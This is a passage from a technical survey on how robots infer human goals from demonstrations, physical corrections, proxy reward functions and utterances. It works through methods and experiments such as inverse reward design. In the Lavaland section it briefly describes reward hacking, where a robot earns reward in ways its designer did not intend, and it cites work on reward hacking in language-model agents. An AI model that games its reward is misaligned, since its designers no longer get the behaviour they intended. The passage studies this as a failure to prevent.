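The study with real people partly addresses that. Ten participants, eight of whom had interacted with robots before, physically corrected a robot arm as it pressed a button, offered coffee or pushed a box. Hoegerman and Losey first showed them the ideal motion for a given set of weights, to provide a right answer for comparison. They measured the error in the inferred weights and the regret, which is the reward lost by the trajectory the robot then planned. Double Metropolis–Hastings had lower error and lower regret than each alternative.

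The participants' corrections built on one another, and accounting for this lowered the error of every method. In one version, the robot treated each correction as a separate choice. In the version with lower error, it treated the whole sequence as a single choice from all possible sequences, which makes the normalizer an integral over sequences. The paper reports the difference in error as significant at p < .001, but its test statistic, F(1, 29) = 10.1, corresponds to about .004. The study had only ten participants, who were reproducing a motion they had just watched. It is encouraging evidence that the normalizer affects what robots learn in practice, but it is too small to rank the methods conclusively.

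### Newer ways around the integral

The problem was still open in 2026. *Contrastive Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models* (2026) calls inference with such normalizers a persistent challenge, and *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) says that sampling reward functions takes a lot of computation because each sample requires planning. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses the importance sampling from guided cost learning. The integral also arises in work on language models, where *rePIRL* (2026) learns a reward for the steps of a model's reasoning from expert examples and approximates the normalizer with reasoning from the model being trained.

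One line of work has the robot search mainly over the long-run values of actions, called Q-values, instead of over reward functions. If the person chooses one action at a time, as in the model of Ramachandran and Amir, the normalizer is a short sum over actions. But its terms are Q-values, and the robot has to plan to get them from a reward function. Going from a full set of Q-values to rewards takes little computation, because each step's reward can be found by subtraction. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a sampler that moves mainly through Q-values and converts them to rewards afterwards, and found it faster than the original method. An alternative that fits an approximate posterior directly gave unreliable estimates of uncertainty. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes a similar weakness in an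 earlier method to tying the posterior to a single estimate of the Q-values, which makes the robot overconfident.

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2025) learns the posterior from simulations, without computing the normalizer. An agent practises reaching many goals in a simulator, and a neural network is trained to predict the goal behind each resulting trajectory. In the garden, this would amount to simulating a thousand people with each goal and counting how many take the gravel path. About 665 of those who want to spare the flowers would take it, and about one of those in a hurry. These counts already reflect the alternatives, so there is no need to sum over them.

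Wantlin and colleagues also prove that omitting the normalizer can matter in principle, by constructing a case in which an existing method imitates the wrong behaviour. That method learns the best behaviour for every reward function but infers the person's reward without the normalizer. Their own guarantee holds if the agent has practised until its behaviour matches the model's ideal. It also requires a simulator and limits the hypotheses to goals that can be expressed as a state of the world.

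Comparing just two options takes the least computation. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) treats a correction as a statement that the new motion is better than the one it replaced. The robot can then infer the person's goal without finding the best trajectory or computing an integral over the alternatives, and without assuming that the person's motion was close to optimal. But it loses the information in everything else the person could have done, and that information was decisive in the garden example.

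## How does a robot judge a physical correction against the best correction?

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug to a table, and a person beside it pushes the arm down because they think it is holding the mug too high. Robots that work near people usually respond with *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave like a spring that yields to the push and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. To keep the mug low, the person has to keep pushing until the task ends. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, proposed treating the push as feedback about the goal. People intervene because the plan looks wrong to them, so the robot should revise its reward function and then replan the rest of the motion.

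### From a push to a trajectory

A push is a force at one moment, so the grounding function has to turn it into a trajectory. It spreads the push along the path the robot had planned:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U

In this formula, ξ_R is the robot's planned trajectory and ξ_H is the deformed one, which the robot treats as the one the person wanted. U lists the force at each moment, which is zero except at the moment of the push, and μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A ties each waypoint to its neighbours, so the push bends the path smoothly while its two ends stay in place, rather than moving only the waypoint under the person's hand.

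The person wants a good trajectory but would also rather not push hard. Write Φ(ξ) for a trajectory's feature totals, such as its closeness to the table added up over all waypoints, and θ for the weights on those features. The score of a correction is

θ · Φ(ξ_H) − λ|ξ_H − ξ_R|²

where λ is the price of effort. The choice set contains every trajectory the person could have produced by pushing, and the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 turns the scores into probabilities.

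### The robot's own plan as the yardstick

The normalizer is again an integral over trajectories, and the robot has about a second to deal with it, because the person is still holding the arm. Bajcsy and colleagues use a Laplace approximation that replaces the integral with the exponentiated score of the robot's current plan. Leaving the plan alone takes no effort, so the likelihood becomes

P(ξ_H | θ) ≈ exp(θ · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − λ|ξ_H − ξ_R|²)

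To save more time, the robot keeps a single estimate of the weights, θ̂, instead of a full belief. Its prior is a bell curve around θ̂ with variance α. The logarithm of the prior times the likelihood, without the terms that don't involve θ, is

θ · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − |θ − θ̂|² / 2α

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

new θ̂ = θ̂ + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

The robot shifts its weights in the direction of the difference in features between the deformed path and the planned one. If the push brought the mug closer to the table, the weight on being close to the table rises, and the robot stays low for the rest of the task.

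This calculation compares the correction with the robot's best guess, not with the best correction under each hypothesis. The approximation requires the plan to score highest under θ, but the robot chose the plan to score highest under θ̂. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller derivation and assumes that the person's trajectory has a higher task reward than the plan under the true goal. If so, the plan is not the best trajectory under that goal.

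The choice of comparison matters even with one feature. Suppose a push lowers the arm by x, the task reward is θx, and effort subtracts x² from it. The best correction under θ is then x = θ/2. If the person lowers the arm by 0.5, that is the best correction for θ = 1. For θ = 4, the best correction is 2, and the smaller push falls short of its score by 2.25. Comparing the push with the best correction therefore favours θ = 1 by a factor of about 9.5. Comparing it with the robot's plan, which scores 0, favours θ = 4 by a factor of about 4.5, because the push gains 0.25 under θ = 1 and 1.75 under θ = 4.

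A gentle push should count as evidence against a strong preference, but it doesn't when the robot compares the push with its own plan. Any downward push then fits a larger weight better, and only the prior keeps the estimate from growing without limit. In practice, the person also limits it by stopping once the arm is low enough and pushing it back up if it goes too low.

Losey and colleagues tested how much their approximations increased regret in a simulation with only two possible goals, so the robot could keep a full belief. When the simulated person followed the Boltzmann model, the normalized regret was 0.55 with the full belief and 0.62 with the fast update. But they had chosen α so that the first update matched the exact one, which would hide some of the overshoot.

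In a study with ten people and a seven-joint robot arm, participants spent less effort and less time pushing the robot when it used the fast update than when it used impedance control. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding at 5.1 and the impedance-controlled robot's at 1.7, but they found neither more predictable. Because the impedance-controlled robot did not learn at all, the study supports learning from pushes in general more than it supports comparing each push with the best possible one.

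### Learning things the person did not mean

A seven-joint arm is hard to push precisely, so someone who means to lower the cup may also tilt it, and the robot then changes its weight on the cup's angle too. Losey and colleagues tested a robot that updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. A simulated person who made imprecise corrections had to correct this robot at 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 for a robot that updated every weight. With twelve real participants, the robot that updated one weight made fewer updates in the wrong direction. It ended with better weights when two features needed correcting, but it learned the height less accurately when only the height needed correcting.

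The remedy fails if the person cares about something that is not among the robot's features. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes the robot's arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance to people, but it detects that the arm has also moved closer to the table, so it learns to stay near the table.

The robot could guard against this by inferring β along with θ. If a correction is far from the best one under every hypothesis, every hypothesis fits best with a low β, and the belief about the goal barely moves. But this joint inference is too slow to run during a push. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β without considering θ:

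1. The robot deforms its planned path and computes the features of the result.
2. It searches for u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same features.
3. It compares the effort in the actual push u with the effort in u*.

All the pushes in this comparison produce the same features and so earn the same task reward, whatever the weights are. They differ only in effort, so θ cancels. The best feedback is now the least effortful push with the same effect, and the shortfall is λ(|u|² − |u*|²). With a Laplace approximation around u*, the log-likelihood is

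−βλ(|u|² − |u*|²) + (k/2) log β + a constant

where k is the number of components in the push, one for each joint. Its derivative with respect to β is zero at

β̂ = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

This estimate is k divided by twice the shortfall. The 2018 paper leaves out λ, but Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues include it in the extended version, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). They call the estimate *situational confidence* because it measures how much the robot should trust its interpretation of the person.

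In a simplified example, a push has three components (down, sideways and forward) and λ = 1. The robot's only feature is closeness to the table, which depends on the downward component alone.

| Push | Down | Sideways | Squared force | Smallest squared force with the same effect | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly down | 2 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 4 | 6 |
| Mostly sideways | 2 | 6 | 40 | 4 | 0.04 |

Both pushes lower the arm by the same amount, so the original update would change the weight equally for both. But a person who only wanted the arm lower had no reason to push sideways with a force of 6. The low β̂ suggests that they wanted something else, such as more space between the arm and their body.

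The estimate depends on the absolute amount of wasted effort as well as the direction of the push. Pushing at the same angle as in the first row but twice as hard wastes four times as much effort, which lowers β̂ from 6 to 1.5. People who push firmly therefore look less reliable than people who push gently with the same accuracy.

To decide what counts as a low β̂, Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to change one particular feature and recorded their corrections. They computed β̂ with that feature in the robot's model and again without it. The estimates were significantly higher with the feature (p = 0.0017) and close to zero without it. The robot can use these two sets of estimates to calculate how likely it is that a new push concerns something it represents. It then multiplies the original update by a number that rises with this probability, from 0, where it ignores the push, to 1,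 where it learns as before.

They then tested the complete method with twelve participants. The robot carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and it had a feature for the error in only half of the tasks. Everyone saw the desired motion beforehand, so the right answer was known. When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β led to significantly lower regret than keeping it fixed (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning. Neither version could learn what the person wanted in these tasks, but the robot that estimated β left the rest of its motion alone. When the robot had the feature, regret did not differ detectably between the two versions (p = 0.9991).

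### When one push makes sense only with the next

A push can also look wrong because it is only half of what the person means to do. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which two robot arms carry a bag of groceries toward the wrong spot on a table. The person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm toward the right spot but squeezes or stretches the bag, and the second push moves the other arm and restores the bag's shape. A robot that judges each push separately learns from the first push that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

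A small example shows the error. Each push moves one arm one step toward the correct spot. Under the first goal, the score is the total number of steps, minus 2 for each step the arms are out of line. Under the second goal, only the steps count. The person pushes the left arm and then the right.

After the first push, the score under the first goal is 1 − 2 = −1. Doing nothing would have scored 0, so the push has a shortfall of 1. The same push has no shortfall under the second goal. The second push is the best one available under both goals, so it adds no shortfall to either. A robot that adds up the separate shortfalls therefore favours the second goal, which ignores the bag's shape, by e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

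The robot can instead treat the two pushes as a single choice and score it by the sum of the results after each push. Under the first goal, the pushes earn −1 + 2 = 1, and no other pair of actions earns more. The shortfall is then zero under both goals, which removes the false evidence.

Li and colleagues score a sequence of K corrections in a similar way:

D(θ) = sum over t of δ^(K−t) · R(ξ_t, θ) − γ · (sum of the squared forces)

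Here ξ_t is the trajectory after correction t, δ gives earlier trajectories less weight, and γ sets the penalty for effort. The likelihood is approximately exp(D(θ) − D*(θ)), where D*(θ) is the highest score any K corrections could achieve under θ. Unlike the fast update, this method compares a person's corrections with the best possible corrections under each hypothesis.

Finding D* is slow because the robot has to search over both the timing and the forces of the corrections. The algorithm draws the times at random and then optimizes the forces for those times. But D* depends only on the robot's initial plan, the hypothesis and the number of corrections, so the robot can compute it before the task begins and look it up later. Precomputing D* works for a short list of candidate goals but not for a continuum of weights.

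Nine people each corrected the two arms in five trials, and the robot had to identify the right goal out of three. It succeeded 82 percent of the time when it considered the whole sequence of pushes, 53 percent when it considered only the final trajectory, and 31 percent when it treated the pushes as independent, which is no better than guessing. The task favoured the sequence method because no single push could both redirect the bag and keep its shape. In a simpler browser simulation with one robot and fifteen participants, the final trajectory was about as informative as the sequence.

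### The same test for demonstrations

When a person demonstrates a whole task, the robot has time afterwards to infer β and θ together. Bobu and colleagues (2020) used three features: efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. They considered 19 weightings of these features and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. They gave every weighting length one so that values of β could be compared.

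The normalizer requires a set of alternatives to the person's demonstration. To build this set, the researchers drew random weightings of the three features, used a planner to find the best trajectory for each, and kept 1,500 of the results. The demonstration is therefore compared with trajectories that are each close to ideal for some weighting. The researchers concede that this choice has no theoretical justification, though it worked well in practice.

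If a demonstration scores worse than the average alternative under some θ, the best fit for that θ is the lowest β available, because random choice explains the demonstration better than deliberate choice does. When this happens under every θ, the robot cannot tell the hypotheses apart.

Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, passing a laptop on the way. They did this under four conditions.

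| Instruction | Did the robot have the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away from the laptop | Yes | Ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the right weights with a high β |
| Stay away from your body | No | All weightings about equally likely, at the lowest β |
| Stay away from your body, from another starting position | No | Some demonstrations gave a high β for avoiding the laptop |
| Stay close to the table | Yes | A single demonstration was inconclusive, but all twelve together gave the right weights |

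In the first two rows, the method worked as intended. The most likely β was 100 for one good demonstration but about 1 when the robot pooled all twelve laptop demonstrations, because two people had come too close to the laptop. The robot still identified the right goal.

In the third row, some paths away from the person's body also led away from the laptop because of the new starting position. One of the robot's features explained these paths well, so the robot was wrongly confident. The remaining demonstrations took a short path that ignored the laptop and correctly produced a low β.

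The table task failed for a different reason. The robot added up the distance to the table over the whole path, so the best trajectory went straight down to the tabletop and then slid along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seemed more natural to them but counted as a poor attempt by the robot's measure.

### Goals the robot cannot represent

Bobu and colleagues regard the kind of error in the third row as perhaps their method's biggest limitation. When a person corrects the robot for a goal outside its model, the correction can look like a slightly noisy attempt at a goal inside the model. The sideways push had a low β̂ only because pushing the arm away from the person was not the same as pushing it toward the table. If the person had been leaning over the arm, pushing it away would have meant pushing it down, and β̂ would have been high.

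Giving the robot more features does not solve this problem and can make it harder to notice, because the more hypotheses a robot has, the more likely it is that one of them fits any single correction by accident. Bobu and colleagues suggest collecting more varied feedback, since a wrong hypothesis that explains one piece of feedback becomes less and less likely to explain all of it. They also acknowledge that a low β could mean either that the robot lacks a feature or that the person does not choose in the way the Boltzmann rule assumes.

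A robot with low confidence can ignore the correction or stop and ask what the person meant. Bobu and colleagues also propose switching to a richer set of hypotheses when none of the current ones fits, but they did not test this, and it would require more data and computation. According to *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), existing methods for combining several kinds of feedback needed either prior information about the tasks a person might have in mind or reinforcement learning to find the best trajectory.

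Later work has made more progress on features that the robot has but the person taught badly. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that looks for features the demonstrations left poorly specified, with a language model flagging those that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the poorly taught ones, and asks the person to compare pairs of trajectories that differ in them. In simulations, this method earned 13 percent more reward than a standard questioning method after five questions and 11 percent more after ten.

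In a study with twelve people, the robot also learned more when it told them which feature it was unsure about. The experimenters gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test whether it could find them itself. The method also requires a set of candidate features. Designers can write these by hand, the robot can learn them from data, or a language model can extract them from a description of the task. If the person's goal depends on something missing from that set, the robot cannot ask about it.

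## What can a written reward function reveal about the intended one?

Demonstrations and pushes are indirect evidence about a goal, and a written reward function may be too, because engineers usually arrive at one by trial and error. They watch what the robot does in a few test environments, adjust the numbers, and stop when the behaviour looks right. The result is a *proxy reward*, which works in those environments but may fail in others.

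Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot treat the proxy reward function as one more piece of feedback about what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She tests the robot on both but doesn't think about lava, so a robot that takes her reward function literally may drive into lava if it later encounters some.

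### From a proxy to a likelihood

A proxy is good feedback to the extent that it makes the robot do what the designer wants in the *training environment*, the one the designer had in mind. The grounding function therefore maps a proxy p to the behaviour of a robot that optimizes p in that environment. Rewards here are weighted sums of features, so we can summarize the behaviour by Φ_p, its average feature totals (how many cells of grass the robot crosses, for example). If the designer intends θ, the probability of writing p is

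P(p | θ) = exp(β · θ · Φ_p) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β · θ · Φ_q) dq

The integral is over every proxy q the designer could have written, and β now measures how well the designer writes rewards. The weights in p affect the likelihood only through the behaviour they produce.

Each term of the integral contains Φ_q. To find it, the robot has to solve a full planning problem for each proxy q, working out what it would do in the training environment if q were its reward function. The plan for q doesn't depend on θ, so *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) computes each plan once and reuses it for every hypothesis.

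Bayes' rule also requires an integral over intended rewards, which takes no further planning. The two integrals are easy to confuse. A reviewer for NIPS (2017), which accepted the original paper, at first thought the integral over proxies should have been over intended rewards.

### Why the robot stays uncertain about lava

Suppose the training yard has two routes to the target, a dirt path of six cells and a shortcut over four cells of grass. Alice's proxy gives −1 for each cell of dirt, −3 for each cell of grass, and 0 for lava because she forgot about it. The robot considers three rewards she might have intended.

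| Intended reward | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Score of dirt path | Score of grass shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: avoid grass and lava | −1 | −3 | −20 | −6 | −12 |
| B: avoid grass, seek lava | −1 | −3 | +20 | −6 | −12 |
| C: avoid lava only | −1 | −1 | −20 | −6 | −4 |

Her proxy sends the robot along the dirt path. Assume that half of the proxies she could have written do the same, the other half send it over the grass, and β = 1. Under A, the chance that she writes a dirt-path proxy is exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−12)), or 0.998. The chance is the same under B, and 0.12 under C. With equal priors, the posterior probabilities are 47 percent for A, 47 percent for B and 6 percent for C.

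The robot has learned that Alice probably dislikes grass, but nothing about lava, because A and B produce the same behaviour in a yard without lava. The result would have been the same if she had written −20 or +20 for lava. The robot's belief about how likely A is relative to B comes entirely from its prior.

### Two approximations

With more features, the robot can't list all the proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first approximate the integral by drawing proxies at random:

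Z(θ) ≈ exp(β · θ · Φ_θ) + sum of exp(β · θ · Φ_q) over the sampled proxies q

The first term represents a designer who writes down exactly what she intends. (The paper prints this term without its exponential, apparently by mistake.) If the robot plans perfectly, no other proxy can score higher than hers under θ, so hers is the best feedback, and keeping only this term would reduce the likelihood to exp(−β · shortfall). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that including the term helped. Without it, a hypothesis can look too likely because none of the sampled proxies produces behaviour that is optimal under it. Including the term requires solving an extra planning problem for every hypothesis.

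The other approximation borrows the normalizer of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the trajectory model of Ziebart and colleagues. It integrates over trajectories ξ instead of proxies:

P(p | θ) ≈ exp(β · θ · Φ_p) / (∫ exp(θ · Φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

Suppose Alice had given β demonstrations whose features average Φ_p. Each demonstration ξ has likelihood exp(θ · Φ(ξ)) divided by the integral. Multiplying the β likelihoods gives exp(β · θ · Φ_p) in the numerator and raises the integral to the power β. The robot therefore works out what the proxy would make it do in training, treats this behavior as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The number of demonstrations β is higher when the robot has more confidence in Alice as a designer.

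Both versions ignore a constant added to the features, but they can differ in how strong they make the evidence. If Alice doesn't care which route the robot takes, the original model gives her an even chance of writing a proxy that leads to the dirt path, so hypothesis A can never be more than twice as likely as indifference, however large β becomes. The approximation with β = 5 adds evidence that Alice never gave, because it uses imaginary demonstrations. Under indifference, five people would all have had to choose the dirt path by chance, so if the two routes are the only trajectories, A is about 32 times as likely as indifference.

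### Acting on the belief

Suppose the robot now has to cross a new yard. One route has two cells of dirt and one of lava, and a detour has eight cells of dirt. Alice's proxy scores the routes −2 and −8, so a robot that follows it literally drives through the lava. A robot that maximizes expected reward under the posterior does the same, because A and B nearly cancel and the average lava weight is only about −1.1.

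Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot risk-averse. It draws reward functions from the posterior and picks the trajectory with the best worst-case score under those functions. The lava route scores −22 at worst and the detour −8, so the robot takes the detour.

But worst-case planning, unlike the inference, is sensitive to constants added to the scores. Suppose we add 100 to every route's score under A and C. The lava route now scores 78 under A and C and 18 under B, while the detour scores 92 under A and C and −8 under B. B now gives both routes their worst scores, so the robot compares only 18 with −8 and drives into the lava.

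The robot can fix this by measuring each trajectory against a reference point. If it subtracts the score of the familiar six-cell dirt path under each hypothesis, the added 100 disappears, and the worst cases become −16 for the lava route and −2 for the detour. The choice of reference matters because the reference always scores zero and so becomes the default. If the lava route were the reference, the robot would take it unless the detour scored higher under every hypothesis.

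Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references:

- the starting state, which makes an uncertain robot stay where it is;
- the average features of the proxy's behaviour in training, which makes it imitate what it did there;
- the logarithm of the maximum-entropy normalizer, which compares each trajectory with everything else the robot could do.

The training features worked best. The researchers suspect this is because the test maps resembled the training maps closely enough for the robot to find a similar path. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

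Taking the worst case separately at each step, instead of once for the whole trajectory, gave an even larger improvement. A robot that samples only a few reward functions may not have one that gives low reward to every unfamiliar kind of terrain. When the robot takes the worst case at each step, each kind needs a low reward in only one of the samples.

### Lavaland

The experiments used Lavaland, a grid world with target, dirt, grass and lava cells. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered lava, and the baseline was a robot that optimized the proxy literally.

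In the two simpler conditions, the robot's features identified the terrain directly and the experimenters chose proxies at random. One condition had a feature for lava that was always zero in training, as in Alice's yard. The other tested *reward hacking*, in which a system earns reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The robot had two sensors that agreed during training, but in testing one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A proxy that relied on the second sensor would lead the robot to lava. Relying on either sensor produces the same behaviour in the training data, so the inference leaves both possibilities open and a cautious robot heads for a target on which the sensors agree.

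In the two harder conditions, lava had no feature of its own. Each terrain type produced 50 noisy numbers, and the designer wanted to give +1 to the target, +0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these three terrains. Many sets of 50 weights would have worked equally well in training, but they assign different rewards to lava, so a cautious robot can avoid lava without a concept of it. In the other version, the designer trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and attached the rewards to the labels.

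Robots that inferred the intended reward and planned cautiously entered lava substantially less often than the literal robot. The paper does not rank the two approximations. Results with the fitted linear reward were close to those in the simpler conditions. Every method did much worse with the classifier. The classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one lava cell as the target, and the robot had to infer a linear reward from behaviour it had planned using the classifier's labels.

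The measure favours caution, since a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not report how much reward the robots gave up to stay safe, but they acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They also note that the method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would be right. No human designer took part in the experiment, although a NIPS reviewer had asked for a test with rewards from people.

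Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tested cautious robots on 12-by-12 grids. While the reward was still uncertain, these robots stayed close to the start and got much less reward than robots that maximized expected reward. Liampas calls this *blindness to success*. Subtracting the variance of the possible rewards from their average, with a coefficient of 1, gave lower regret and more predictable rewards than worst-case planning. A very large coefficient could be dangerous, since the robot might choose a predictably harmful action over a good one with uncertain results.

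### Asking for more than one reward function

The length of the message from which a designer builds a proxy limits how much that single proxy can reveal about the intended reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures this information in bits and proves a lower bound on how many are needed before a highly capable agent can safely optimize the proxy literally. The bound is the product of two factors, one that grows as safe outcomes become rarer and another that grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about. If no outcome is achievable with an average probability above one in a million, the second factor is at least a million, because the designer has to specify that many fallback options.

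The main theorem assumes that the agent can't learn anything about one outcome's reward from another's, whereas rewards built from features are useful because they generalize across outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement can still be enormous. They don't use inverse reward design, but they similarly recommend continuing to learn what people want after deployment.

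Mindermann and colleagues have the robot ask the designer to choose between reward functions. In their example, Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her proxy until her software picks the right flight, a nonstop one for $7, without noticing that she forgot to penalize overnight flights. Her final proxy shows only which flight she likes best. The robot can then ask her to choose between two deliberately incomplete reward functions, one that would make the software pick an $8 daytime flight and one that would make it pick a $6 overnight flight. Neither flight is ideal, but her choice reveals how much she dislikes flying overnight.

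These small questions also make the normalizer Z(θ) easy to compute, because the choice set contains only the reward functions on offer and Z(θ) is a sum of two or five terms instead of an integral. In simulations, as few as five answers to randomly chosen small questions led to lower regret in new environments than the original method did. Questions chosen for their expected information lowered regret further. When the true reward included interactions between features, a robot that assumed a simple weighted sum became confident but performed badly. All the answers came from simulated designers who followed the Boltzmann rule.

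Such questions can't reveal the weight of a feature that never appears in the training environment, so they would not have helped with lava. Liampas collects environments that the robot encounters in use and asks about those. In tests that again used simulated answers, the robot needed about 40 belief updates to reach the best performance when new features appeared in each batch, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start.

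*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) provides the best evidence from people. Designers write a separate proxy for each environment, and the robot multiplies the proxies' likelihoods, each with its own normalizer. Thirty people did this for a grid world and 60 for a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. On average, writing separate proxies took 51.4 percent less time than tuning one reward function for all the environments together, and the result had 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. In the grid world, treating the jointly tuned function as a proxy also lowered its regret, but separate proxies still did better.

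The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With two or all five, the approaches performed about the same. Ratner and colleagues also found that proxies revealed more when they were harder to write. When only a few reward functions produced the desired path, people took longer to find one, but it led to lower regret because fewer wrong reward functions could have produced the same path.

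In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) let the robot choose the next environment for the designer to look at. It picks the one where it expects the designer's proxy reward to reduce its uncertainty most. This requires planning for every sampled hypothesis in every candidate environment, so 500 hypotheses and 100 candidates would take 50,000 plans per round. Fourteen robotics experts used the method to design rewards for a simulated car changing lanes. Their cars broke fewer of seven rules, such as not colliding or leaving the road, than when the environments were chosen at random or for their apparent difficulty. Some of the proposed scenes also showed near misses that a count of rule violations would have overlooked. The method would help Alice only if her simulator could generate lava.

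Direct applications of inverse reward design in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), which infers the objectives of language models, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) both cite *Inverse Reward Design*. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shares that paper's premise that every proxy is imperfect, but it hedges by calibrating how a model's answers are selected and does not infer the intended reward. In *RDA* (2026), an AI agent writes the reward function from a person's instruction. Applying inverse reward design there would require a model of the mistakes the AI makes as a designer.

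### When designers repeat their mistakes

The Boltzmann rule treats a designer's mistakes as random. This matters most when the robot combines several proxies, because multiplying their likelihoods assumes that their errors are independent. Suppose Alice writes proxies for five yards like the first one, but her simulator doesn't show damage to the grass, so all five proxies send the robot over the lawn. With β = 0.2, each favours hypothesis C, under which grass doesn't matter, over A by 2.6 to 1. The robot multiplies these odds to get 116 to 1, or 99 percent confidence. But all five errors have the same cause, so the last four proxies add no information, and the correct odds are still at most 2.6 to 1.

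Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their model implicitly assumes independent errors of this kind, and they leave systematic errors and experiments with human designers to future work. Ratner and colleagues ran experiments with people, but they showed participants the path the robot should take, so the results show how well people tune weights but can't show what they forget to consider. One version of He and Dragan's method weakens independence further. The designer revises a single proxy to cover a growing set of environments, and the robot counts every revision as new evidence about all of them, so after four rounds it has counted the first environment four times.

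Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study what a robot should do when two reward functions conflict, as when Alice says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake. If the robot multiplies two confident likelihoods and at least one of the models behind them is wrong, every hypothesis fits badly, and rescaling the results to sum to one can produce a confident but meaningless belief. They propose that the robot instead simulate some trajectories that optimize the first reward function and some that optimize the second, infer a single reward function from the mixture, and repeat this with different proportions. They prove that optimizing any of the resulting reward functions earns at least as much true reward as optimizing the worse of the two originals.

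Even with this guarantee, the true reward may not be among the candidates. Suppose one reward function gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. If both 3s are mistakes, the person wants pasta, but the robot turns the flour into dough, which suits cake and toast but rules out pasta. A second version also includes reward functions that take some weights from one source and some from the other, so the robot keeps the flour. Keeping it is better if mistakes affect each weight independently, though the robot then makes nothing until it learns more. Neither version protects against a mistake that both sources share, because the robot treats their agreement as evidence of what the person wants.

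## What can be inferred from what a person could have said but did not?

Inverse reward design treats a proxy reward as a message that the designer chose over other possible messages. Listeners interpret ordinary speech in a similar way. If a teacher says that some of her students passed an exam, we usually conclude that others failed, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had passed. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences, which he called *implicatures*, by assuming that speakers are trying to cooperate. According to Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023) in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, the listener has to assume that the teacher is trying to be informative, that she knows all the results, and that it would have been relevant to say "all" if that were true. Under these assumptions, her choice of "some" suggests that not all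 of the students passed.

### The rational speech act model

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned this reasoning into a probability model, which linguists now call the *rational speech act* model. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out its three layers:

1. A *literal listener* rules out every state of the world in which the utterance is false. L(s | u) is this listener's belief in state s after hearing utterance u.
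2. A *speaker* who knows the true state prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to believe it.
3. A *pragmatic listener* uses Bayes' rule to work out which state would have made the speaker choose that utterance.

The speaker follows the Boltzmann rule:

S(u | s) = exp(β · [log L(s | u) − cost(u)]) / Z(s)

Here cost(u) is the effort of saying u. The hypotheses are now states of the world instead of reward functions. Z(s) sums over the choice set, which contains every utterance the speaker could have used.

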